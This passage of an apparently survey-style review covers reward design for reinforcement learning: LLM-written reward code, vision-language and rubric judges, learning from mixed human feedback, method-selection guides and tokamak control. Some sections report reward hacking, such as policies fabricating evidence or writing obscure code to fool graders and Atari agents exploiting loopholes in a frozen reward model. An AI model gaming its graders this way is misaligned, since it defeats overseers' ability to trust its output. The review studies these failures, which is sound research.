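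A fair comparison with a hand-written reward has to count the training steps used in this search. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a policy that trains for 100,000 steps after a search that tested 20 rewards for 10,000 steps each, which makes the real total 300,000 steps. Some systems reduce this total by reusing stored steps and recomputing their rewards for each new candidate, which works because a new reward doesn't change how the environment behaves. Even so, training dozens of policies is practical mainly in a fast simulator, since many of the candidate rewards would make a physical robot behave badly.

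### Models that judge recordings of robots

Reward code needs variables such as a drawer's exact position, which a simulator provides but a camera doesn't. A vision-language model can instead judge a recording. It can classify the robot's attempt as a success or failure, score its progress or choose the better of two images. The image comparisons can then train a smaller reward model, as human comparisons do, so the large model doesn't have to run at every training step.

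*OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's judgments of real robot videos with human labels. For each video, GPT-5 received the instruction and 32 frames. It recognised 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes, so it tends to underreport success.

Even this cautious judge could give misleading rewards to a policy early in training. If half of a policy's attempts succeed, 87% of the attempts that the judge passes are real successes. If only 5% succeed, that figure drops to 26%, because far more of the attempts are failures that the judge could pass by mistake.

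Random mistakes would slow learning without changing its direction, since a real success would receive an average reward of 0.66 and a failure 0.10. But a judge's mistakes usually have a pattern. If the judge labels some type of failure a success more than 66% of the time, that failure receives a higher average reward than doing the task, and training will tend to produce it.

A designer can make the judge stricter. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a model prompted for a plain yes or no accepted too many failed attempts as successes. Counting an attempt as a success only if the model's probability of "yes" was above 0.8 greatly reduced these errors. A higher threshold usually also rejects more real successes.

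Larger general models aren't necessarily better judges. *RoboReward* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress out of five. A specialised model with 8 billion parameters had the smallest average error, 0.67 points. The average error was 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5, 0.85 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.89 for GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better, but individual mistakes can be much larger than these averages. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model made for robotics, gave a 5 to a robot that missed the handle and left a drawer closed, and a 2 to one that pulled the drawer open.

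High accuracy can also hide poor performance on rare cases. *DreamTrue* (2026) trained a model to find defects in robot videos and tested it on 4,893 clips. The model's average accuracy was 86%. For defects in the robot itself, accuracy was 97%, but a measure that gives equal weight to clips with and without defects was only 69%. Probably one of the two kinds is rare and the model often gets it wrong. If the defective clips are the rare ones, the model often misses defects, which is the kind of error a policy could most easily exploit.

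Some errors occur because the camera image lacks the necessary information. The 2026 review points out that a hand near a cup can look much like one gripping it firmly. A larger model doesn't solve this, but a second camera or a force sensor might. Errors can also come from the wording of the task. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an open judge of robot success, cites work on models that give the same recording contradictory rewards when someone rephrases the instruction.

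### Grading text with principles and rubrics

A language model can use written principles to judge things no program can check, such as whether an essay is good or medical advice is sensible. In constitutional AI, a well-known version that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers according to a principle, and a reward model learns from these comparisons. DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward came from similar comparisons.

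A rubric makes the principles more specific. It lists criteria for a good answer and gives each a number of points. A language model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points and divides by the maximum. Suppose someone asks about earache, and the rubric is as follows:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says when to see a doctor | 5 |
| Asks about fever | 3 |
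| Uses plain language | 2 |
| Recommends leftover antibiotics | −5 |

An answer that says when to see a doctor and uses plain language gets 7 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.7. Imperfect answers can get different rewards, which gives GRPO a training signal even when none of them would pass a strict test.

In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained models with rubric rewards and reported gains of up to about 30% on a medical benchmark over rewards based on a single overall rating. A rubric splits a judgement into small questions that are easier for the grader to answer, and a designer can see which criterion an answer failed.

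However, a rubric score is usually a weighted sum, so it has the same weaknesses as other weighted sums. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but also recommends leftover antibiotics gets 0.5, the same as a harmless answer that only says when to see a doctor. A designer can avoid this by giving 0 to any answer with a dangerous recommendation. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a similar safeguard for code, where a reward for good reasoning depends on whether the program works.

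A policy can also learn to raise its score from the grader without giving better answers. The survey describes models that fabricate evidence or invent logical steps to support their answers. A criterion such as "supports its claims with evidence" encourages this if the grader sees only the answer and can't look up the sources. Models can also write obscure code that hides its errors. Adding criteria may not help, because each one gives the policy another quality to imitate.

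A model can also grade an agent's work one step at a time. *RLAnything* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. The grader receives a summary of earlier actions, the two latest images of the screen and the action between them, and scores that action 1 or −1. This provides feedback long before the task ends, but the grader has to predict whether a step will be useful. For programming tasks, a model in the same system writes unit tests, so the reward comes partly from running code.

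### Five levels of trust

The 2026 review proposes five levels of evidence that a reward is trustworthy. The corridor, where the agent should walk right to cell 4, shows how a reward can fail at each:

| Level | What it requires | A failure in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Format validity | The software can read the reward | The code uses a variable that doesn't exist |
| Execution validity | It runs safely in every state | A reward of 1/distance divides by zero at the goal |
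| Semantic validity | It rises with real progress | The code confuses left and right |
| Behavioural validity | A policy trained on it behaves as wanted | With a bonus of 0.5 per step right, the agent loops forever |
| Structural assurance | It has properties that someone can verify without relying on experiments | The same bonus isn't potential-based, so the shaping theorem doesn't protect it |

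A higher level doesn't include the lower ones. Potential-based shaping with a useless potential has structural assurance but no semantic validity.

Systems that write code reach the first two levels easily, because a reward that doesn't run can't train a policy. In every environment, at least one of Eureka's first 16 rewards ran. The third level is harder to reach. The review warns that the most dangerous errors are in code that runs normally but rewards the wrong physical quantity, for example because the model misread the direction of an axis. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) found mismatches between the code and the environment's variables or interface when models wrote rewards from basic prompts. It also found a few rewards whose guidance was too weak. The tests of robot judges against human labels also belong at this level.

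Eureka and R²E provide some evidence at the fourth level, since they train policies and measure the results. But their measures can miss behaviour such as throwing the package. The Reward Design Agent goes further by examining recordings, although it relies on a model to evaluate them. Full behavioural evidence would also require deliberately searching for ways to exploit the reward.

Both Ma and colleagues and Chang and colleagues trained policies on their chosen rewards with five random seeds. These runs show how stable training is with those rewards but, as the review notes, they don't show that the language model would reliably write an equally good reward if someone ran the search again. A reward may also be overfitted to the environments used to select it, so the review recommends keeping some tasks or seeds for a final test.

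None of these three systems reaches the fifth level, because they let the model write almost any code, but the review describes others that reach it. One 2026 system uses broad knowledge of tasks to estimate a robot's progress from several camera views, then adds the estimate to the task reward through shaping. This shaping is mathematically guaranteed to preserve the policies that are optimal under the existing task reward, so someone must already have a sound success test.

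### Who decides what counts as good

The search for reward code has a simple mathematical form. If T(r) is the policy that results from training on a reward r, and F is the fitness function, the best reward is

r* = arg max F(T(r))

*LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) applies this formula to routing through a satellite network, a problem far from robotics. The language model proposes r, but F must come from elsewhere. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls this a serious limitation of Eureka, because the system can't define good performance.

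If F is a sound success test, this is hardly a problem, and the language model is simply doing reward shaping by finding a dense reward that leads to success. A larger search may make things worse if F leaves something out, because picking the best of 400 rewards by an imperfect measure also favours policies that exploit the measure's faults, much as over-optimising a reward model does.

Ma and colleagues showed how the fitness function F can differ from what people want. For a running humanoid, F was forward speed. In a separate experiment, a person watched the humanoid and described in ordinary words what to change, and GPT-4 revised the reward from these comments. The resulting humanoid ran a little more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait. A large majority of 20 people preferred it to the version selected for speed.

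There is strong evidence that language models save people work, at least in simulation. People still have to choose a method, because the models produce reward code, scores or comparisons, which have the same weaknesses as when people supply them.

The Reward Design Agent comes closest to doing without a fitness function, since it uses a model's scores to select rewards. But the model scores each policy against an instruction, and the humanoid benchmark didn't include any, so Lee and colleagues had to write one for each task. Their instruction for the package task required the humanoid to "maintain contact" while pushing, so throwing the package counted as a failure.

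## What each kind of feedback reveals, and what combining them gains

Demonstrations, comparisons and even hand-written rewards are all evidence of what somebody wants, so one program might be able to learn from all of them. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make the best case for such a universal method. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice in which the person picks one option from a set and is more likely to pick a better one. Each option stands for something the robot could do:

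| Feedback | Options the person chose from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two recordings | The recorded behaviour |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Push on a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it on | Staying where it is, or carrying on |
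| Instruction in words | Every instruction the person could have given | Any trajectory that fits the instruction |
| Hand-written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What the robot does in training with that reward |

### One formula for many kinds of feedback

If r is the reward the person has in mind, the probability that they choose option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

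Here r(c) is the return of the behaviour that c stands for, and the sum is over all the options. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a high β they almost always choose the best. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose a robot is about to cross a rug to reach a goal worth 2. Either the rug doesn't matter, or crossing it subtracts 3 from that, which makes the trip worth −1. Stopping is worth 0. With β = 1, the person would switch the robot off 12% of the time if the rug doesn't matter and 73% of the time if it does. If the robot initially considers both cases equally likely and the person switches it off, the probability that the rug matters rises from 50% to 73 / (73 + 12), or 86%.

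We can now combine different kinds of feedback. Suppose the same person later watches recordings of the robot crossing the rug and taking a detour worth 1, and prefers the detour. The formula gives this choice a probability of 27% if the rug doesn't matter and 88% if it does. Multiplying the probabilities of the earlier choice and this one in each case raises the probability that the rug matters to 95%.

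Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that must move efficiently and keep suitable distances from a person and a table. They began with a hand-written reward that worked in two training scenes. Many other rewards produced the same movements there, but some brought the arm too close to the person in two new scenes. One improved trajectory and one comparison ruled out every reward that behaved wrongly in any of the four scenes.

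### What the designer still has to supply

The formula lets a designer interpret different kinds of feedback in the same way, but the designer must still list the options for each kind, match them to behaviour and choose a value for β. The application determines which kinds of feedback people can give. The calculation is often too large to do exactly, because the options for a demonstration include every possible trajectory.

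The choice of β has a large effect. If the designer sets it to 0.1 in the rug example, switching the robot off raises the probability that the rug matters only from 50% to 54%. At β = 3, the probability rises to 99.7%.

A person's choice of which kind of feedback to give is also evidence of what they want, as when they switch the robot off although they could have pushed it round the rug. Jeon and colleagues tested this idea in a simulated grid with lava, where a person could either correct the robot or switch it off. A robot that took the unused option into account did better in new grids when the simulated person chose carefully between the two. When the person chose at random, taking the unused option into account led to large losses.

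A robot can also use the formula to choose which kind of feedback to request. It estimates how much each kind is likely to reduce its uncertainty, and can subtract a penalty for the person's time. Jeon and colleagues tested this with demonstrations and comparisons on eight grids of 625 cells, four for learning and four for testing. They averaged the results over 50 true rewards, with ten questions for each.

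Demonstrations were more useful at first, because one demonstration can rule out many rewards, while comparisons were more useful later for making fine distinctions. Choosing between the two at each step led to smaller losses than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the best order could differ with real people, especially if they find the task hard to demonstrate.

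### What unlimited data cannot settle

Even a perfect learner with unlimited feedback may be unable to tell some rewards apart. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. "Noisy" here means that people's mistakes follow the pattern the formula predicts, with a known β.

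| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Flawless demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the demonstrator visits |
| Noisy demonstrations | Potential-based shaping, moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average, and changes to steps the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to steps the agent can never reach |
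| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only changes to steps that can't happen |
| Flawless comparisons of clips of any length | Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, changes to steps that can't happen and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order of the rewards |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about the reward than flawless ones. If β is 1 and someone prefers a one-step clip to an empty clip 73% of the time, the reward for that step must be 1. If they always prefer it, the reward could be any positive number. In practice, as with the gamble, people often choose the lower-reward clip too rarely to measure. Recovering the reward also requires clips of different lengths, because adding a constant to every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of the same length.

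An ambiguity in the reward matters only if the rewards that fit the data would lead to different results in the designer's intended use. Almost any of these sources is enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where people gave the feedback. The exception is comparisons made without error when actions have random results, because the order of the outcomes doesn't show which gambles are worth taking.

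An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can be serious in another. Suppose a robot can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or try to jump across a gap, which ends the episode. Half of its jumps land safely. The true reward is 4 for landing and −2 for falling, an average of 1. Noisy demonstrations would fit the reverse, −2 for landing and 4 for falling, equally well because the average is the same. Jumping is the best policy under either reward, so the ambiguity is harmless here.

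| Chance of landing | Average true reward for jumping | Average reversed reward for jumping |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (demonstrations) | 1 | 1 |
| 90% (better robot) | 3.4 | −1.4 |
| 10% (worse robot) | −1.4 | 3.4 |

An agent trained on the reversed reward would jump when it will probably fall and not jump when jumping is safe. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large when the reward can depend on an action's outcome, as it does here. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes change at all, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function that fits the original data gives the action that average in the new environment.

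A few comparisons between recordings of a landing and a fall would probably rule out the reversed reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each source rules out something the other doesn't. But they note that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single environment. Feedback from several environments may therefore help more than a second kind of feedback from the same one. In the example, watching how often a demonstrator jumps with the better robot would also rule out the reversed reward.

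These theorems describe the most that each source can reveal. They don't show how many answers a learner needs, and they assume that the learner has the right model of how people choose.

### Telling goals from mistakes

That last assumption is harder to justify than it looks because behaviour depends on both a person's goals and how they plan, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Someone who always walks right in the corridor may want to reach cell 4 and plan well, may want to avoid cell 4 but always choose the worst action for doing so, or may have no goal and just be following a habit.

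All three accounts fit the behaviour perfectly, and observing more environments doesn't solve this problem. For any behaviour and any reward, some way of planning would produce that behaviour from that reward. An agent that makes no assumptions about how people plan therefore can't rule out any reward. Whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the worst possible loss.

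Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the way of planning. Every account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the "habit" account contains hardly anything else, so it is among the shortest. The account in which the person wants the opposite and plans badly is only slightly longer than the sensible one, because it only reverses two signs.

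A realistic account of a person is probably much longer, since it has to include their biases. For example, people offer different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the simple accounts for any reasonable programming language. They conjecture that realistic accounts are longer, and support this with informal arguments.

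Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning rewards is hopeless. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. A designer can build in similar assumptions. The choice formula already contains one, since a positive β rules out people who prefer worse options. They also see promise in *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases* (2019), which starts by assuming noisy but sensible choices and then adjusts its model of planning to fit a biased agent.

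Their argument shows that learning a reward requires some assumption about people, but many such assumptions are reasonable. For example, few people would think that someone walking to a door is trying to avoid it. The practical danger is an assumption that is plausible but slightly wrong, because more data can then make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

In the rug example, suppose a nervous owner switches the robot off on half of its trips, whether or not anything is wrong. A learner that assumes β = 1 predicts a switch-off on 12% of trips if the rug doesn't matter and on 73% if it does. The true rate of 50% fits the second case better. After 20 trips, ten of them interrupted, the learner puts the probability that the rug matters at 99.8%, even though the owner's choices contained no information about whether it does.

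People who are still learning a task pose a similar problem. Even when a learner's choices come to follow the formula, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' method for recovering the reward requires the observer to know β and the sum of the rewards for all the actions. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

### Six kinds of feedback in ten environments

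The most direct way to test whether one kind of feedback is best is to try several on the same tasks. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this with six walking or swimming robots, one task for a robot arm and three driving tasks, all simulated. Programs that had access to the true reward or to expert policies took the place of people:

| Feedback | What the program provided |
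|---|---|
| Ratings | A score from 1 to 10 for a clip |
| Comparisons | The better of two clips |
| Demonstrations | A clip of an expert policy |
| Corrections | An expert's improved version of a clip |
| Descriptions | The average reward for a group of similar states and actions |
| Comparisons of descriptions | The better of two such groups |

For each environment, they made five datasets, each with 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps or 10,000 groups. They trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then used that model to train an agent and scored the agent by the true reward.

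The ranking changed with the environment. The two kinds of description generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best with the swimming robot. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, which are the usual choice. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. But with the swimming robot and a four-legged one, every kind did much worse than the true reward.

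The ranking also depended on the amount and quality of the feedback. When feedback was scarce, comparisons held up relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. When Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback, descriptions were the least affected. Moderate errors sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections, perhaps because the errors kept the reward model from relying on tiny differences between clips.

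As in Tien and colleagues' experiments, an accurate reward model did not always produce a good agent. The reward models for the four-legged robot were accurate, but the agents did poorly. The reward models for the humanoid were less accurate than those for the other robots, yet some agents came close to the experts, especially those trained on demonstrations.

The success of descriptions is less impressive than it looks because each one gives the learner a number taken directly from the true reward, while a comparison only shows which of two clips is better. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. The learner also received a lot of feedback. At the three to five seconds per answer that contractors took in the 2017 experiments, 10,000 comparisons would take one person 8 to 14 hours.

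The study is good evidence that the best kind of feedback varies, but it doesn't show which kind gives the best results per hour of a real person's time. If descriptions took little time to collect, they would be a sensible default for most of these tasks.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Atari games show more clearly that either demonstrations or comparisons can work better, depending on the task. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested each source alone and both together on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. In Private Eye, which requires a lot of exploration, comparisons alone led to no progress and copying demonstrations was hard to beat. In Enduro, the demonstrator played relatively poorly, and comparisons alone did better than demonstrations.

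The combined method first trains the policy to copy an expert. Then, as in the 2017 experiments, a judge compares pairs of short clips while the agent plays. In most runs, the judge was a program that used the game's score, and it compared up to 6,800 pairs per game.

Combining the two helps because demonstrations take the agent to parts of the game it would rarely find by chance, and comparisons let it improve on the expert. With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement.

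The benefit varied a great deal between games, and adding a source sometimes made the result worse:

| Game | What happened |
|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Comparisons alone led to no progress, but the combination beat copying |
| Qbert | 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without |
| Enduro | Adding demonstrations to comparisons made the agent worse |
| Private Eye | Adding comparisons to demonstrations made the agent much worse, unless the reward model also learned to prefer the demonstrations |
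| Breakout | Teaching the reward model to prefer the demonstrations made the agent worse, because the expert missed the best strategy |

Human judges did about as well as the program in most games and better in BeamRider. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because they tried to encourage promising behaviour as well as judge results. In games that required exploration, such encouragement tended to trap the agent in repetitive behaviour. Designers face the same problem when they add bonuses by hand. Demonstrations gave more consistent guidance.

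Combining the sources did not prevent reward hacking either. When Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent on a finished reward model that was no longer updated, the agent found loopholes in the model in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They saw no lasting reward hacking while the judge kept comparing new clips.

### Fewer questions for a robot

People can't supply thousands of answers for every robot they want to teach. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) reduced the number with a method called DemPref. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the distance to the goal. The program uses demonstrations to estimate which weights are likely, then chooses the comparisons that should rule out the most remaining possibilities.

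With one demonstration, ten comparisons gave as accurate an estimate of the weights as 30 comparisons alone for a simulated car, 35 for a lunar lander and 20 for a robot arm. The demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons.

More demonstrations weren't always better. Three worked better than one for the lander and, early on, for the car. For the robot arm, three worked worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that the arm is harder to control, so its demonstrations were worse, and several poor ones made the program more confident in the wrong weights. Keeping the demonstration as an option in later comparisons helped, mostly when the demonstration was poor.

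They then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained the robot with both inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations, and DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Significantly more people thought the robot trained with DemPref did the task better, and significantly more would choose DemPref for a similar task. Many had struggled to steer the arm. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't try to reach the goal, because it had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the obstacle.

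However, people did not find DemPref significantly easier to use. The program took about 45 seconds to prepare each comparison, and several people complained about the wait. The study had no group that used only comparisons, so the evidence that DemPref beats comparisons alone comes from the simulations.

Averaging several learned rewards is less reliable. Metz and colleagues averaged the reward models from all six of their kinds of feedback. For one walking robot, the combined reward performed as well as the best single kind, but for another it performed at or below the average of the six kinds used separately. Giving more weight to the models that seemed more certain did not solve this. In a smaller, earlier experiment, every combination that left out corrections, the weakest source, outperformed each kind of feedback it included.

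Sources can also disagree because people don't always want a machine to act as they do. Palan and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted a self-driving car to drive less aggressively than they drove themselves. Demonstrations and comparisons from such a driver support different rewards, but the choice formula treats both as evidence of the same one. The learned reward would be a compromise that depends on the amount of each kind of data and the β the designer chose for it. If the aim is a car that people like to ride in, the designer should give more weight to the comparisons.

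## Choosing a method for a given application

Few designers can try six kinds of feedback on their own task, as Metz and colleagues did in simulation. They have to choose a method from what they know beforehand. Six questions settle most of the choice, and it helps to ask them in this order:

1. **Can a program test success?** A test is usually the cheapest source of reward and the easiest to inspect. Even a test of part of the task is worth having, because it can still serve as a check if the reward ends up coming from people.
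2. **How often would an untrained agent pass?** If 300 trial attempts produce no success, the true rate is almost certainly below 1% and the agent will need help. The best kind of help depends on the learning algorithm, since potential-based shaping gives policy-gradient methods no guidance on average.
3. **Can anyone demonstrate the task, and must the agent do better than they can?** If the demonstrator's standard is good enough, copying may avoid the need for a reward altogether. If it isn't, demonstrations can give the agent a start, but the reward should come from a test or from people's judgements.
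4. **Can people judge results, and what does each judgement cost?** At $20 an hour, $1,000 buys 45,000 judgements of four seconds each, which is plenty to train a reward model. If each judgement takes ten minutes, the same money buys only 300. Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance with so few, but 300 answers can set the weights of a few terms that the designer has already chosen.
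5. **How many requirements are there, and which are absolute?** Roy distinguishes rules that allow some tolerance, such as being on time, from those that don't, such as not killing anyone. Weights and constraints suit the tolerant kind. Training can only make violations rare, so the designer has to enforce an absolute rule by other means, such as removing the action that would break it.
6. **What does a wrong reward cost, and can the designer revise it?** The answer seldom changes where the reward comes from, which is why the question comes last. It determines how much checking and protection the reward needs.

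| Question | Answer | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Can a program test success? | Yes, all of it | Use the test as the reward and keep a second set of tests hidden |
| | Only part of it | Use the test for that part and people's judgements for the rest |
| How often does an untrained agent pass? | At least a few per cent of the time | Train on the test alone |
| | Almost never, but someone can score progress and the agent learns values | Add potential-based shaping |
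| | Almost never, in other cases | Begin with demonstrations or easier versions of the task |
| Can anyone demonstrate it? | Yes, well enough, and conditions will stay the same | Copy the demonstrations |
| | Yes, well enough, but goals or surroundings will change | Infer a reward |
| | Yes, but the agent must do better | Copy first, then train on a test or on comparisons |
| Can people judge results? | Yes, thousands of times | Train a reward model and keep collecting comparisons |
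| | Yes, a few hundred times | Choose the reward's terms by hand and fit only the weights |
| | No | Split the task into parts that someone can judge |
| What are the requirements? | One or two that people would trade off | Use weights |
| | Several, each with an acceptable rate of violation | Use constraints |
| | People disagree about the trade-off or haven't settled it | Train a set of policies |
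| | Some are absolute | Enforce those outside the reward |
| What does a wrong reward cost? | One more training run | Experiment freely, perhaps with rewards written by a language model |
| | Injury, damage or a recall | Train in a simulator and add protection that doesn't depend on the reward |

Many projects need methods from several of these rows. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used success tests for some kinds of questions and learned rewards for others. No study has tested whether designers who ask these questions in this order design better rewards.

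### What the published guides recommend

Bahrpeyma offers a selection guide based on the kind of guarantee a designer can hope for, graded from G1 to G5. G1 means there is a proof that the method leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and G2 means there is a proof that the learner reaches them in the limit. G3 covers weaker formal results, such as coming within a known distance of the best return. G4 methods have no proof, but they adjust the reward by measuring performance on the real task. G5 methods are supported only by experiments.

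| Priority | Property of the task | Starting method | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several agents share one reward | A reward for each agent's own contribution, combined with a potential | G1 |
| 2 | A trusted formal specification exists | Shaping derived from the specification | G1 |
| 3 | Preserving the objective is critical to safety | Potentials from the agent's value estimates, or corrected novelty bonuses | G1 |
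| 4 | The objective is hard to specify and people can only compare or rank | Preference-based learning | G4 or G5 |
| 5 | A live trainer is available and affordable | Feedback treated as advice about actions | G3 or G5 |
| 6 | Computation is plentiful and reward design is the bottleneck | Rewards tuned by an outer optimisation or written by language models | G4 |
| 7 | None of these | The same as for priority 3 | G1 |

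In a team of agents, a shared reward doesn't show how much each agent contributed. The recommended method compares the team's result with an estimate of what it would have been without one agent's contribution. For several agents, G1 means that shaping preserves the equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A formal specification might be a diagram of the stages of a job, with the potential rising at each stage. Novelty bonuses reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, and the corrected versions do so without changing which policies are optimal.

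If two rows apply, the one with the higher priority takes precedence, though Bahrpeyma allows a designer to combine them. For a safety-critical team of robots, the designer could use the first row to divide the credit and the third to choose the potential.

The order of the guide's rows can mislead when a task is critical to safety and people can only compare results. The third row then takes priority over the fourth, but its methods preserve an existing objective, and here nobody has written one. A designer therefore has to check whether a sound task reward exists before asking how to preserve it. The guide also has no row for tasks that someone can demonstrate, because it covers rewards that change during training. Bahrpeyma adds that G1 describes the mathematical construction, and that a program built on it can still lose the guarantee, for example by mixing old and new potentials.

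Roy suggests using constraints by default. A constrained problem with only one aim is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so a designer loses nothing by starting with constraints. Training takes longer, but Roy found that the approach saved time overall because the designer needed fewer revisions.

Roy adds that constraints avoid a problem with ordinary bonuses and penalties. Changing a per-step bonus into a penalty to get the opposite behaviour also gives the agent a reason to end the episode early, even by failing. With a constraint on how often something happens, the designer can instead swap the indicator's 1s and 0s and keep the constraint's sign.

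Shi and Knox propose a process for people who aren't experts in reinforcement learning. It starts from a description of the task in words:

1. The designer lists the objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding roadworks both come down to saving time. The designer then finds something measurable for each basic objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds.
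2. An algorithm chooses the cheapest set of measurements to use as the terms of the reward. It can leave out a measurement if the set already accounts for everything that causes it.
3. Someone compares pairs of invented outcomes, and the answers determine the weights.

If only time and money matter, the designer might ask whether a 20-minute trip for $8 is better than a 30-minute trip for $5. Someone who prefers the quicker trip values ten minutes at more than $3. If each further question halves the remaining range of possible values, seven answers narrow it to less than 1% of its original width. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of reward terms. The designer can ask them before training an agent because the outcomes are hypothetical.

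That efficiency comes from assuming that people never answer wrongly. One wrong answer rules out the correct weights, and later questions can't reveal the mistake because they only concern the weights that remain. The second step can also remove a measurement that the third step needs. For example, the algorithm could drop a trip's duration because distance and speed determine it. But duration is distance divided by speed, and no weighted sum of distance and speed ranks all trips by duration.

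The guides disagree most about shaping. Bahrpeyma recommends it by default, while Shi and Knox would add it only if the chosen terms give the agent too little guidance. In lecture slides from 2024, Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. But Bahrpeyma's defaults are forms of shaping that preserve the optimal policies, and Knox mainly objects to shaping that nobody has shown to be safe, so they disagree less than it seems. Knox also suggests keeping any shaping in a separate function from the task reward, which is sensible whichever side is right because it lets the designer measure the two separately.

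Shi and Knox also disagree with Roy about how to combine requirements. They use a weighted sum, and Knox's slides advise designers to try "stubbornly" to make one work, while Roy prefers thresholds. A designer could use Shi and Knox's first step to decide what to measure, then set a threshold wherever people can name an acceptable rate and fit weights for the rest.

No evidence from practitioners supports this advice. Shi and Knox report no experiments, Bahrpeyma's comparisons are judgements about the literature, and Roy's recommendation comes from experiments with agents at Ubisoft, not from a study of designers. Knox's slides state that "there are no best practices" yet. Of 24 experts surveyed for that work, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

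### Controlling plasma in a fusion reactor

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel that holds hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to control TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network reads the machine's magnetic sensors and sets the voltages of 19 coils ten thousand times a second.

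In this plasma-control task, a program can measure success only in a simulator, which calculates the plasma's shape at every step. The real machine has no sensor that shows the shape directly. The simulator is enough because the network uses the reward only during training. Even an untrained network gets useful feedback, because a conventional controller creates the plasma and hands it over in a stable state, and the reward rises gradually as the errors shrink.

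Demonstrations were less promising. Degrave and colleagues considered learning from records of past experiments but doubted that the records were varied enough, and new shapes have few records or none. One of their experiments held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The reward specified only steady positions and rising currents, so the network could choose the shapes. Nobody needed to judge recordings either, because a program can measure the errors more precisely than a person can.

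The task has many requirements, including the plasma's shape, position and current. For each one, the program converts the error into a score between 0 and 1, then combines the scores. One formula for this is

reward = Σ wᵢxᵢexp(αxᵢ) / Σ wᵢexp(αxᵢ)

where xᵢ is a score, wᵢ is its weight and α is zero or negative. Suppose two equally weighted scores are 0.9 and 0.3. At α = 0 the reward is their average, 0.6. At α = −5 it is 0.33, so the network gains most by improving the worse score. Unlike a weighted sum, this formula can favour a compromise that is moderately good at everything.

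Some limits, such as the maximum current in a coil, are stricter. If the network breaks one in the simulator, the episode ends with a large penalty. This makes violations unlikely on the real machine but can't rule them out. Degrave and colleagues therefore recommend a separate safeguard, such as a simpler backup controller, on any tokamak that can't tolerate a sudden loss of the plasma.

The network worked on the real machine without further training. In the main test, its average error was 0.75 cm for the shape and about 0.5% for the current, well within the targets of 2 cm and 3%.

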